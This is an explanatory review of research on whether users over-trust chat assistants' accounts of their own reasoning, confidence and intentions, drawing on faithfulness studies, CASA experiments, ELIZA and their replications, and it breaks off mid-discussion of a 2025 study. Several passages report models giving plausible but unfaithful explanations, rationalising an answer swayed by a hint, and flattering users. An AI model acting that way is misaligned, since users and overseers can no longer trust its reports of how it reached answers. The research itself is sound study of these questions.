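# Do users over-trust what chat assistants say about their own reasoning and intentions?

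## What chat assistants say about themselves, and how over-trust is measured

Chat assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more of it, one small piece (a token) at a time. Most of what an assistant writes is about the outside world, such as a recipe, a tax rule or a spreadsheet fix, but a fair amount is about the assistant itself. It may describe the steps behind an answer, give a number for how certain it is, say what it is about to do, or apologise for a mistake. Self-description here means any statement of this kind.

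Researchers disagree about whether users give assistants' self-descriptions more weight than they deserve. Some expect people to take an assistant's word about itself much as they would take a colleague's. Others expect people to discount whatever a machine says about its own workings, and a third group holds that the accounts are accurate enough to justify some belief. The question is hard to settle partly because experiments on "trust" in assistants often measure quite different things.

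### Kinds of self-description

Many current models generate working text before they answer, trying approaches and checking intermediate results. This text is called the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought". Users may see the trace, a summary of it, or nothing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?". The summary is written in the first person. It describes the question as straightforward, raises the idea of mentioning the city's charm, and ends with a decision to keep the reply short.

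If a user asks which of two laptops to buy, gets a recommendation, and then asks "why that one?", the reply is an after-the-fact explanation, a justification that the model writes after giving its answer. Users often don't have to ask for a justification. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that models rarely give an answer alone and add supporting details by default.

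When a chat assistant says "I'm about 90% sure the museum closes on Mondays," it is stating its confidence. In principle, this is the easiest kind of self-description to check. A researcher can collect many answers given with 90% confidence and count how many are right. If about nine in ten are, the stated confidence is well calibrated.

A stated intention is a statement about what the assistant will do next, such as "I'll work on a copy and leave your original file alone." Assistants that write code or operate other software routinely make such statements. Anthropic's *Thinking*, another guide for developers, includes a sample progress update in which the assistant announces an edit to a file just before making it.

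Assistants also make claims about themselves when they apologize, as in "You're right, I gave you last year's deadline. Sorry, I should have checked the date." The user can verify that the deadline was wrong, but not that the assistant got it wrong because it skipped a check.

The reasoning that users read is often a summary of the raw trace. Anthropic tells developers that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". A second model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. On Anthropic's recent models, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary on request. A later version of its guide, which covers newer models, adds that even reasoning carried over from one turn to the next stays unreadable to the developer. Google makes quite a strong claim for its paraphrases. *Gemini thinking*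 describes "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the raw thoughts, but advises developers to read them to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion".

Some models do expose the raw text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used one of these, DeepSeek R1, to show people real traces in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, and had a different model write the summaries. Findings about raw traces may therefore not carry over to users of the most popular assistants. A summary can also mislead, either because the trace misrepresents what drove the answer or because the summary misrepresents the trace. A later explanation adds errors of its own. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models acknowledge the influence of reasoning that was in their trace, and reports that they don't.

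### Right, plausible, faithful

Suppose a student gives a chat assistant a multiple-choice chemistry question and adds, "my teacher thinks it's B." The assistant picks B and explains the choice with a paragraph about electron shells. Discussions of "trustworthy explanations" tend to conflate three questions: whether B is right, whether the paragraph convinces the student, and whether the assistant picked B because of the chemistry or because of the remark about the teacher.

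The second question is about plausibility and the third about faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it matches human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. The paragraph about electron shells could be sound chemistry supporting a correct answer and still be unfaithful, if the model would have picked C had the teacher said C.

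An explanation can also be faithful to how the model reached its answer but wrong about the problem. In one task set by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT had to work out how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. It assumed the wrong board size and got the wrong answer. If it really used that assumption to get its answer, its explanation was faithful despite the mistake.

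How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing because of its technical terms. But medical expertise can't reveal whether the explanation is faithful, because that depends on the model. Kim and colleagues call faithfulness extremely difficult to evaluate even for a model's developers, especially without access to the model's internals.

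An example from Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, shows why careful reading isn't enough. They wanted to know how much each step of a trace matters to the final answer. Their method is to cut the trace off at a given point, let the model finish from there many times over (50 times per step in their main dataset), and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Call that share V for the text before a step, and Q for the text with the step included. The importance of the step is then the difference:

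A = Q − V

In a trace for a competition geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This sentence had no measured effect on the model's chance of reaching the final answer. A later, similar sentence suggested an error in the coordinates of point A. It led the model to find a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues present this measure as a complement to tests of faithfulness, and having no effect doesn't make a statement false. Still, a reader who takes the first sentence for the turning point would misunderstand how the model reached its answer, and couldn't discover the mistake from the wording.

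### Accepting an answer and believing an account

An explanation can lead a user to accept the assistant's answer, and can also lead the user to believe that it describes how the assistant reached that answer.

Kim and colleagues distinguish an explanation of the answer from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. They use "explanation" in the first sense, to mean details that support the answer, and assume nothing about what went on in the model. They interviewed 16 people who were using ChatGPT. Nine took its responses to be somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers, often because the responses came in steps or cited sources. Three participants with high technical knowledge rejected this idea outright, and one of them said the model was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

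Either effect can occur without the other. A user may find the argument in the chemistry paragraph sound and accept B, but have no opinion on whether the model followed that argument. Another user may believe that the rice calculation shows what the model did, see a mistake in it, and reject the answer for that reason.

Most experiments measure the first effect. In the large experiment that Kim and colleagues ran after the interviews, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers recorded whether each participant's final answer matched Theta's, whether it was correct, how long it took, and how confident the participant felt. They also measured plausibility by asking whether the response seemed to offer a good justification, but they did not ask whether the explanation described how Theta had reached its answer. Palod and colleagues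 came closer by having participants rate, after each problem, whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But people can feel helped by a false explanation, and the researchers did not compare the ratings with any test of whether the explanations were true.

Over-trust in what assistants say about their reasoning and intentions depends on whether users believe it. Even when an answer is right, the assistant's account of how it got there matters if the user relies on that account for anything else. Suppose an employer asks an assistant to rank job applicants and reads that experience decided the order. If the applicants' names played a part, the employer may be content with this ranking but badly wrong about the next hundred. The problem is starker with stated intentions, because there is no answer to accept. If an assistant says it will leave the original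 file alone, the user has to either believe it or make a backup.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust is an attitude, a user's belief about the assistant's reliability, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer, skipping a check or handing over a task. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review research on AI-assisted decisions and insist on separating trust from reliance, because researchers can't tell from high trust whether a user followed the right advice or the wrong advice.

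Either trust or reliance can occur without the other. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A tired programmer may accept code without much trust in the assistant that wrote it. So acceptance alone is weak evidence that the user believes the answer or the explanation that came with it.

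Over-trust means believing or relying on something more than its accuracy warrants. That something may be an assistant's answer or its account of itself, so it needs to be named each time. The standard terms for answers are fairly settled. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Researchers hope for appropriate reliance, which Raees and Papangelis, following earlier work, define as the ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Discrimination is central to that definition, and a single percentage can't capture it.

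### Measures for answers

Three numbers do most of the work: the share of right answers that users accept, the share of wrong answers that they accept, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod and colleagues call the third one "false trust":

false trust = accepted answers that are wrong ÷ all accepted answers

In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right. A user sees the answers first with no account of the assistant's reasoning, then with an account in style X, and then with one in style Y. The example assumes that the user forgets each viewing before the next.

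| | Right answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | Accepted in all | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% | 60 |
| Account X | 40 | 30 | 70 | 43% | 60 |
| Account Y | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30% | 70 |

A correct judgement is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. With no account, the user accepts 30 of the 50 right answers and rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones, making 60 correct judgements. Account X raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 80% and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%, so the user still makes 60 correct judgements (40 + 20). Account X would look like a success if we measured only acceptance of right answers, but it persuades the user to accept more answers without helping them tell which are right. With account Y, the user makes 70 correct judgements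 (35 + 35).

As the column for total answers accepted shows, a study that recorded only how often people agree with the assistant would find a large effect for X and none for Y, although Y is the one that helped. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies from their review if they measured only things like agreement, accuracy or switching to the AI's answer. They included 22 papers from 729 search results.

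The share of accepted answers that are wrong has a weakness too. A very suspicious user who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, gets zero, the best possible score, despite rejecting 49 other right answers. Palod and colleagues make much the same point about users who reject nearly everything, so they also report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. When half the answers are right, the number of correct judgements out of 100 is 50 plus half the gap between those two rates in percentage points. The gap is 20 points with no account and with X, and 40 with Y.

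Experimenters choose to make half the answers right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and so was the AI in the study by Palod and colleagues, who explain that with a nearly perfect assistant, false trust would be rare under every condition and the differences would vanish. This design is sensible, but it affects how to read the results. If the same user, with the same habits, has an assistant that gives 95 right answers in 100, then with account X the user accepts 76 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so under 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. The user judges 78 answers correctly with X, 70 with Y and 60 with no account. The merely persuasive account, X, is now the most useful because accepting more answers is usually the right thing to do. Accepting everything would score 95, so the user relies on the assistant too little overall, while still accepting three of the five wrong answers.

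An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can show whether an assistant's explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. If the explanation only makes people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, the harm outside the laboratory depends on how often the assistant errs and how serious its errors are. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a programmer who accepts code with a security hole, and the harm from one such mistake may outweigh many minutes saved.

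### A measure for belief in the account

The natural measure of over-trust in accounts is the percentage that users judge faithful minus the percentage that are faithful. If users judge 80 out of 100 accounts faithful and 50 are, the gap is 30 percentage points and users over-trust the accounts. A negative gap would mean that users trust the accounts too little.

Users can judge badly even when the gap is zero. If 50 accounts are faithful, they might call 50 faithful but pick the wrong ones. Measuring their judgement here also takes two rates, the share of faithful accounts that users believe and the share of unfaithful accounts that they believe. Far fewer studies test how people judge accounts than how they judge answers. In one example, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people to identify which steps in a reasoning text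 had influenced later steps. They determined the correct answers by measuring what happens when the text changes. Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

The second number in the gap, how often accounts are faithful, is harder to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use stand-ins. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts several of them. In some tests, researchers alter the trace and check whether the answer changes as it should. In others, they plant a cue in the question, like the remark about the teacher, and check whether the trace mentions the cue when the cue changes the answer. They also make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and see what happens to the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test by prediction. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without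 its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a closely related question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. This property is usually called simulatability, and one advantage of measuring it is that users need it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests that alter the input are suitable for language models. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and removing a single comma can also change its answer. It may also give the same answer after researchers delete the words its explanation cited, because it is drawing on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this last result can count as evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but they warn that altered or artificial inputs may introduce new patterns for the model to exploit. Two studies that use different tests could therefore disagree about whether users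 over-trust the same accounts.

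## The view that people trust chat assistants' accounts as they trust people's

Some researchers expect users to take an assistant's word about itself as they would a colleague's. They argue that people have conversational habits, such as believing what others say about themselves, and apply them to anything that can hold a conversation. This idea is nearly as old as conversational software, and it doesn't assume that users mistake the assistant for a person.

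### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could exchange typed messages with a user in English. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and used a rule for the keyword it found to turn the user's sentence into a reply, without representing anything the user was talking about. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", the program could return "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

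ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' statements back to them. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, explains this choice by citing Weizenbaum's later remark that the setting made it simple to create an "illusion of mutual understanding". Weizenbaum explained how the illusion arises in his 1966 paper on ELIZA. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and so attributed purposes to the program that it didn't have.

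Weizenbaum wrote that some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. His secretary, by his later account, had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. In 1966, Weizenbaum suggested that a program loses its magic once someone explains how it works. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described his alarm at how quickly a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people.

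The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion, since people also like privacy when they write in a diary. ELIZA also made few claims about itself for anyone to believe. But the story raises the testable possibility that people treat a program as company even when they know it is a program.

### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University took published findings about how people treat each other and repeated the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. They concluded that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, while denying that they do. This conclusion is usually called "computers are social actors", or CASA.

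The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. If a teacher asks you how the lesson went, you will probably give a kinder answer than you would give to a stranger who asked about the same teacher. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass describe looking for the same difference when the teacher was a computer. They brought 22 people to a laboratory, one at a time, and told them they would learn about various topics from a computer and then evaluate it. Its black-and-white screen showed only text and buttons. The computer presented twenty facts, such as a poll result about how many American teenagers kiss on the first date, and after each one the participant indicated how much they had already known. Participants thought their answers affected which facts came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then gave them a test, marked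 it, and displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job.

Half of the participants evaluated the computer they had just used on that same computer, and the other half did so on another computer across the room. Both groups rated how well the same 22 adjectives, including "accurate", "competent" and "friendly", described the session. People who answered on the computer that had taught them gave more positive ratings on 20 of the 22. Their ratings also varied less, as would be expected if politeness led people to give similar answers.

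Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment with a paper questionnaire in place of the second computer, in case something about that computer's position had made people harsher. They then ran a version in which the computers spoke. They found the same difference each time, and it was no larger with voices than with text.

After the experiment, Reeves and Nass explained their prediction to the participants. All of the participants said confidently that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer, and never would. They were well placed to know better than to be polite to one, since Reeves and Nass had chosen people who used computers every day, many of whom also wrote programs. None of them had guessed that the study was about politeness.

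Colleagues objected that participants might have been polite to the programmer rather than the computer. Reeves and Nass replied that nobody reported having thought about the programmer, which is slightly awkward given their view that people can't report why they respond as they do. Their better reply was that participants who had used two computers assumed one person had programmed both, so if they were being polite to the programmer, they should have been just as polite at the second computer. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) tested the objection directly by giving everyone an identical session but telling some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently.

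The politeness study provides limited evidence about trust. The first experiment had only 11 people in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and some later attempts to replicate CASA findings have failed. The experiment also can't show whether the computer's praise of itself improved anyone's opinion, because every participant saw that message. The researchers themselves thought that people who answered on the same computer were being less honest, and people can be polite to a computer without believing it. Reeves and Nass did draw a lesson that matters for research on trust. They concluded that nobody should use a computer to collect opinions about itself, as happens when a chat assistant ends a conversation by asking for a rating.

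### Flattery and favours

Two other Stanford experiments come closer to testing belief and reliance. In the first, reported in *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. The insincere-praise group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they were doing. Compared with people who got generic feedback, they still felt better, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better. Their responses resembled those of people who received sincere praise.

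Flattery does not always increase trust, at least with current chatbots. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four assistants. Participants became more sceptical if the assistant both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them.

The second experiment, reported in Fogg and Nass (1997), *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, measured what people did. First, 76 people used a computer to search for information. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. Everyone could then do as many colour comparisons as they liked on a computer's screen, supposedly to help it build a palette suited to human eyes. Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed with the same computer did 11.0 comparisons on average, against 5.9 for those who moved to an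 identical machine. They also spent 104 seconds on the task instead of 60 and made fewer mistakes. People who had received mediocre results did worse work for the same computer than for a different one.

This result is harder to explain as politeness on a questionnaire, because participants spent time and effort helping the computer. They had no obligation to it, and their help would have been just as useful on the identical machine next to it.

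### Social rules without thinking

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain such results with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People follow many familiar social routines, such as answering a question or returning a favour, "mindlessly", meaning that a few cues start the routine and people overlook details that ought to stop it. If a computer supplies the cues, people follow the routine without considering that they are dealing with a machine, unless something draws their attention to that fact.

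This mechanism doesn't require anyone to believe that the computer is human. Reeves and Nass regard that belief as rare, and they found social responses in people who would have dismissed it. Their evolutionary explanation is that for most of human history anything that behaved socially was a person, so responding to it as one did little harm. This explanation is hard to test, and the mechanism works equally well if people learn the routines in childhood. Reeves and Nass add that people can override the response, but that doing so takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or distracted.

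Researchers disagree about which cues are enough to produce a social response. Nass's list included language, a voice, a face, interactivity and filling a role that people usually fill, such as teacher. Lombard and Xu (2021) revised the theory in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*. They class language as a secondary cue, neither necessary nor sufficient, since a label on a water bottle also uses language. But they think a technology's ability to respond to its user is sufficient by itself. They also cite findings that social responses are stronger when a machine's wording is informal and friendly rather than formal or cold, and when the machine refers to itself.

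Chat assistants have most of the cues on these lists. They take turns, answer the user's particular question, do the work of tutors and advisers, and say "I". If Lombard and Xu are right about self-reference, an assistant that describes its reasoning in the first person gives users both an account to believe and another cue to treat it as a speaker.

### Speakers as authorities on their own minds

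The social rule that matters most for self-descriptions, more than politeness or reciprocity, is that we normally treat people as authorities on their own minds. If a friend says "I've got a headache" or "I was planning to call you tonight", you don't usually ask for evidence. You may suspect a lie, but you would need a special reason to think that your friend was sincere and mistaken. Philosophers call this first-person authority. Donald Davidson's 1984 paper "First Person Authority" describes it as a presumption that speakers are not mistaken about what they themselves believe, want or intend, which doesn't extend to what they say about other people's minds.

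If users apply this rule to chat assistants, they will check an assistant's claim about when a museum closes more readily than its claim about why it recommended the museum. Anybody can be wrong about a closing time, but an assistant's account of its own reasons sounds like a report from the only one in a position to know them.

Even people's explanations of their own judgements deserve less trust than they usually get. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviewed evidence that people often can't say what influenced their judgements. In one of their own studies, they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether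 it might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

In another study, participants memorised pairs of words and then named products. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When asked why, they gave sensible reasons (Tide was the best-known brand, their mother used it, they liked the box) but did not mention the word pair.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their judgements without observing the causes. They infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why people do things, and experience the result as a memory. As evidence, they showed that people who had only heard an experiment described tended to guess the same causes that its participants reported. If they are right, a listener is unlikely to notice when a speaker's explanation is wrong, because the listener shares the beliefs behind it and would have come up with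 the same one. In the terms used for chat assistants, such an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which contains many such explanations.

The rule is less bad when people talk about their own sensations and plans. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know much more about these than observers do. When a colleague says "I'll leave your file alone", you have good reason to believe it, because the colleague knows what they mean to do and will have to face you if they do something else. A language model may or may not have comparable knowledge of what it will do next, but a user who trusts its promise as they would the colleague's has assumed that it does.

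None of the Stanford experiments tested whether people extend this authority to machines, so the claim that they do is extrapolated from findings about manners and favours. The interviews by Kim and colleagues lend it some support, but the participants who took ChatGPT's responses as faithful often gave a reason for doing so, which means they weren't simply following a rule.

### Empty reasons

If people defer to speakers about their own reasons, the content of the reason might hardly matter. Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested something close to this in 1978. An experimenter asked people about to use a photocopier to let him or her go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The request was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other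 person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed.

| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large request | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small request, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Everyone who wants to use a photocopier has to make copies, so people seem to have responded to the word "because" and ignored what followed. Popular retellings often leave out the result for larger requests, where the empty reason achieved nothing and the real one still helped. People can evidently tell an empty reason from a real one when they have some motive to listen.

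Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals. One group saw no explanation, one saw a real explanation, and one saw a "placebic" explanation, which had the form of a reason but contained no information. Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. The "may" is appropriate because an experiment with 30 people in three groups could easily miss a real difference between the two kinds of explanation. A meal recommendation is also a small request, and Langer's results suggest that empty reasons tend to work for small requests.

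Many after-the-fact explanations contain hardly more information than the one in Langer's photocopier study. An assistant that recommends a laptop "because it best matches your needs" has only restated the recommendation. Langer's evidence suggests that a user with little at stake may find that enough, while someone about to spend a month's wages would want specific reasons, such as battery life.

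### Experiments with current chatbots

The Stanford computers could do little more than display fixed text. Two studies from 2026 examine whether the way a modern chatbot talks changes how much people trust it.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), ran an online experiment with 477 people and an assistant that gave false information. They tested a less conversational and a more conversational version of the assistant, each with four different arrangements for checking the answer, making eight groups. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State, reports that participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose one question from a prepared set, read the reply and rated how credible it was. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than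 chemotherapy.

People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement or of detecting emotion. Conversational wording made people less likely to apply it. This supports the view, but it also suggests that people have negative beliefs about machines to begin with, and that conversational wording stops them from bringing those beliefs to mind.

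The four checking arrangements were a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that participants had to press before continuing, an optional button, and nothing at all. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so. People who chose to check may have been more suspicious from the start, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking itself lowers trust. Reeves and Nass would have predicted that the icon would fail, since people can easily read past a reminder on the screen, whereas pressing a button interrupts their routine.

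This experiment shows that a conversational manner can make people believe false statements. Because all of the information in it was false, it can't show whether people also became worse at telling false statements from true ones. A friendlier assistant with accurate answers might have gained just as much trust and deserved it. The claims were also about ginger and cancer, not the assistant.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 people, most of them around 20 years old, and told them all that they would be talking to an AI chatbot. Each person discussed one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, over 18 short interactions, for a total of more than 2,000. For 58 participants, instructions to the underlying model varied the chatbot's warmth and competence, with three levels of each. For the other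 57, the instructions varied how well it seemed to understand the user's perspective and how far it seemed to share the user's feelings. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second interaction.

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust. Going from the lowest to the highest level raised the rating by about 2.3 points, mostly between the lowest level and the middle one. The same change in warmth added about 0.6. Seeming to understand the user's perspective added about 0.5, and seeming to share the user's feelings had no measurable effect. Warmth raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot was by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on them.

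These results give some support to the view that people judge chatbots as they judge each other, because psychologists find that warmth and competence are the two qualities most central to how people judge other people. The 0.6-point difference for warmth is the best evidence, since a friendly tone doesn't make an answer about biology more likely to be right. The 2.3-point difference for competence is ambiguous. A model told to be less competent probably gave worse answers, and trusting it less would then be good judgement. Kadambi and colleagues measured what people felt about the chatbot but did not compare this with its accuracy, so their results can't distinguish good judgement from a tendency to judge chatbots like people.

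Their results do count against a cruder version of the view, in which people trust chatbots because they see them as human. Participants who discussed personal topics rated the chatbot as more human-like than those who discussed biology or history did, but they didn't trust it more. This is compatible with CASA, which doesn't require people to see the machine as human.

### What to expect if the view is right

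On this view, when an assistant explains itself, the rates at which users believe faithful and unfaithful accounts should both rise by about the same amount. Under the social rule, people respond to being given a reason, and they are given one in both cases. Like the user with account X in the earlier invented example, users would become more trusting but no better at telling faithful accounts from unfaithful ones. A stated intention or an apology should also raise trust, as a colleague's would, even if the assistant's later behaviour doesn't change.

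If this view is right, knowing how language models work should offer little protection against over-trust. Reeves and Nass found that people who wrote programs were polite to computers, and Fogg and Nass found that a computer's praise worked on people who knew it was empty. Interviews and surveys would then understate the problem, because a user can sincerely say that the assistant is only predicting text and accept its explanation a minute later. Yet some of the technically knowledgeable people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed did reject ChatGPT's accounts of itself. Someone who holds this view would say that this shows only what they think when an interviewer raises the question, and that learning more would require watching their everyday use of ChatGPT.

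People's behaviour could refute this view, even though their denials count as further evidence for it. Researchers could show people true and false accounts of the same answers, tell them that a program wrote the accounts, and record which ones they act on when they would lose something by being wrong. The comparison with a colleague is wrong if people act on the true accounts much more often than the false ones, or if they give both much less weight than they would give the same words from a person.

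## The view that people discount what machines say about themselves

Other researchers expect people to give a machine's account of itself very little weight, because decades of recorded voices, error messages and pop-up helpers have taught them how little such messages mean. Callers who repeatedly hear "your call is important to us" don't take it as evidence of anyone's feelings. On this view, users treat a chat assistant's "I've checked this carefully" in much the same way.

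### Repeating the politeness experiment

If people apply social rules to machines without thinking, the Stanford experiments should still produce the same results today. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in which people rated a computer, answering either on that computer or on a different one. The new version had 132 participants, compared with 20 in the two original groups, and followed the original scripts closely. The computer again praised its own teaching, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

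In the original study, the average score was 5.6 for people who answered on the same computer and 4.5 for people who answered on the other one. Heyselaar's replication found an average of 5.7 for both groups. Ratings in the replication also varied as much on the same computer as on the other, so there was no sign that participants were telling the computer white lies.

Heyselaar cautions that participants used to online storage may have assumed the two modern computers were connected and been polite on both. Both groups gave ratings close to those of the original polite group, which is consistent with that explanation. But Dutch students in 2022 may also rate things more generously than Stanford students did in the early 1990s.

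Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) found no support for their prediction that people would rate a robot most kindly when the robot itself asked for the ratings. In their study, 107 students at a military university in Munich talked briefly with Pepper, a humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. Pepper talks and gestures, which should make it harder to treat as a mere machine. The students then rated Pepper and the conversation, with Pepper, a different robot or a tablet collecting the ratings. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the study as a failed replication.

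Carolus and colleagues (2018) found that people rated a smartphone no more kindly when they answered on that phone than on another laboratory phone, but they rated it more harshly when they answered on their own phones.

The original groups were so small that only a very large difference could be statistically significant, so the published result probably exaggerates any real effect and may be a fluke. The failures to replicate it therefore don't necessarily mean that people have changed.

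### Does the effect wear off?

Heyselaar thinks a better explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Computer users in the early 1990s mostly wrote documents and emails, and few had used a computer that taught them something and then praised itself. Heyselaar cites research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank within three weeks. In another study, people's ratings of a chatbot "friend" fell with each conversation.

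All this is compatible with the view that people trust chat assistants as they trust each other, because chat assistants are new and far more social than a desktop computer that displays facts about American teenagers. Heyselaar partly agrees, and thinks that people still respond socially to current chatbots because they are novel, but may stop within a generation. Sundar, whom McVerry quotes, says this is the first time in the history of technology that a machine can hold an unscripted conversation. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, people trusted false health claims more when the assistant was chattier, which also suggests that social cues still have some effect.

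Novelty doesn't explain the failed replications very well, though. Pepper had a face, a voice and hands, and only five of the students in Munich had taken part in a robot experiment before, so if people are polite to new machines, they should have been polite to Pepper. Heyselaar also has to count a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar technology and a lost robot asking for help in 2016 as new. Someone who didn't know the results probably wouldn't have sorted them that way.

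### Scripts for machines

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, accept that people follow mindless routines but doubt that they learn them only from other people. A social script is a remembered sequence of behaviour for a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer at a bar. In the early 1990s, people facing a computer may have had only their scripts for dealing with other people. By 2019, 81% of American adults owned a smartphone, and talking to a voice assistant like Amazon's Alexa had become ordinary. Gambino and colleagues argue that this experience has given people scripts specific to machines, which they follow as thoughtlessly as their scripts for dealing with people.

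Habit could explain why people discount what an assistant says about itself. Someone who has learned to dismiss cookie notices and talk over automated phone menus would ignore such statements too, without needing any theory of language models.

But people also learn from experience to trust machines. Hardly anyone doubts a calculator's answer, for example. Gambino and colleagues cite one study in which children's social responses to robots faded over time and another in which people came to trust a smartphone assistant over two months. They don't say what the new scripts contain and leave that to later research. Their theory allows for a chat assistant script that amounts to either "ignore the chatter" or "it's usually right".

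### Seeing a mind and taking advice

A common worry is that people who see a mind in a chatbot will trust it too much. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether seeing a mind in a chatbot was associated with trusting it more. In July and August 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was.

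Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. About half gave their ratings before the quiz and the rest afterwards.

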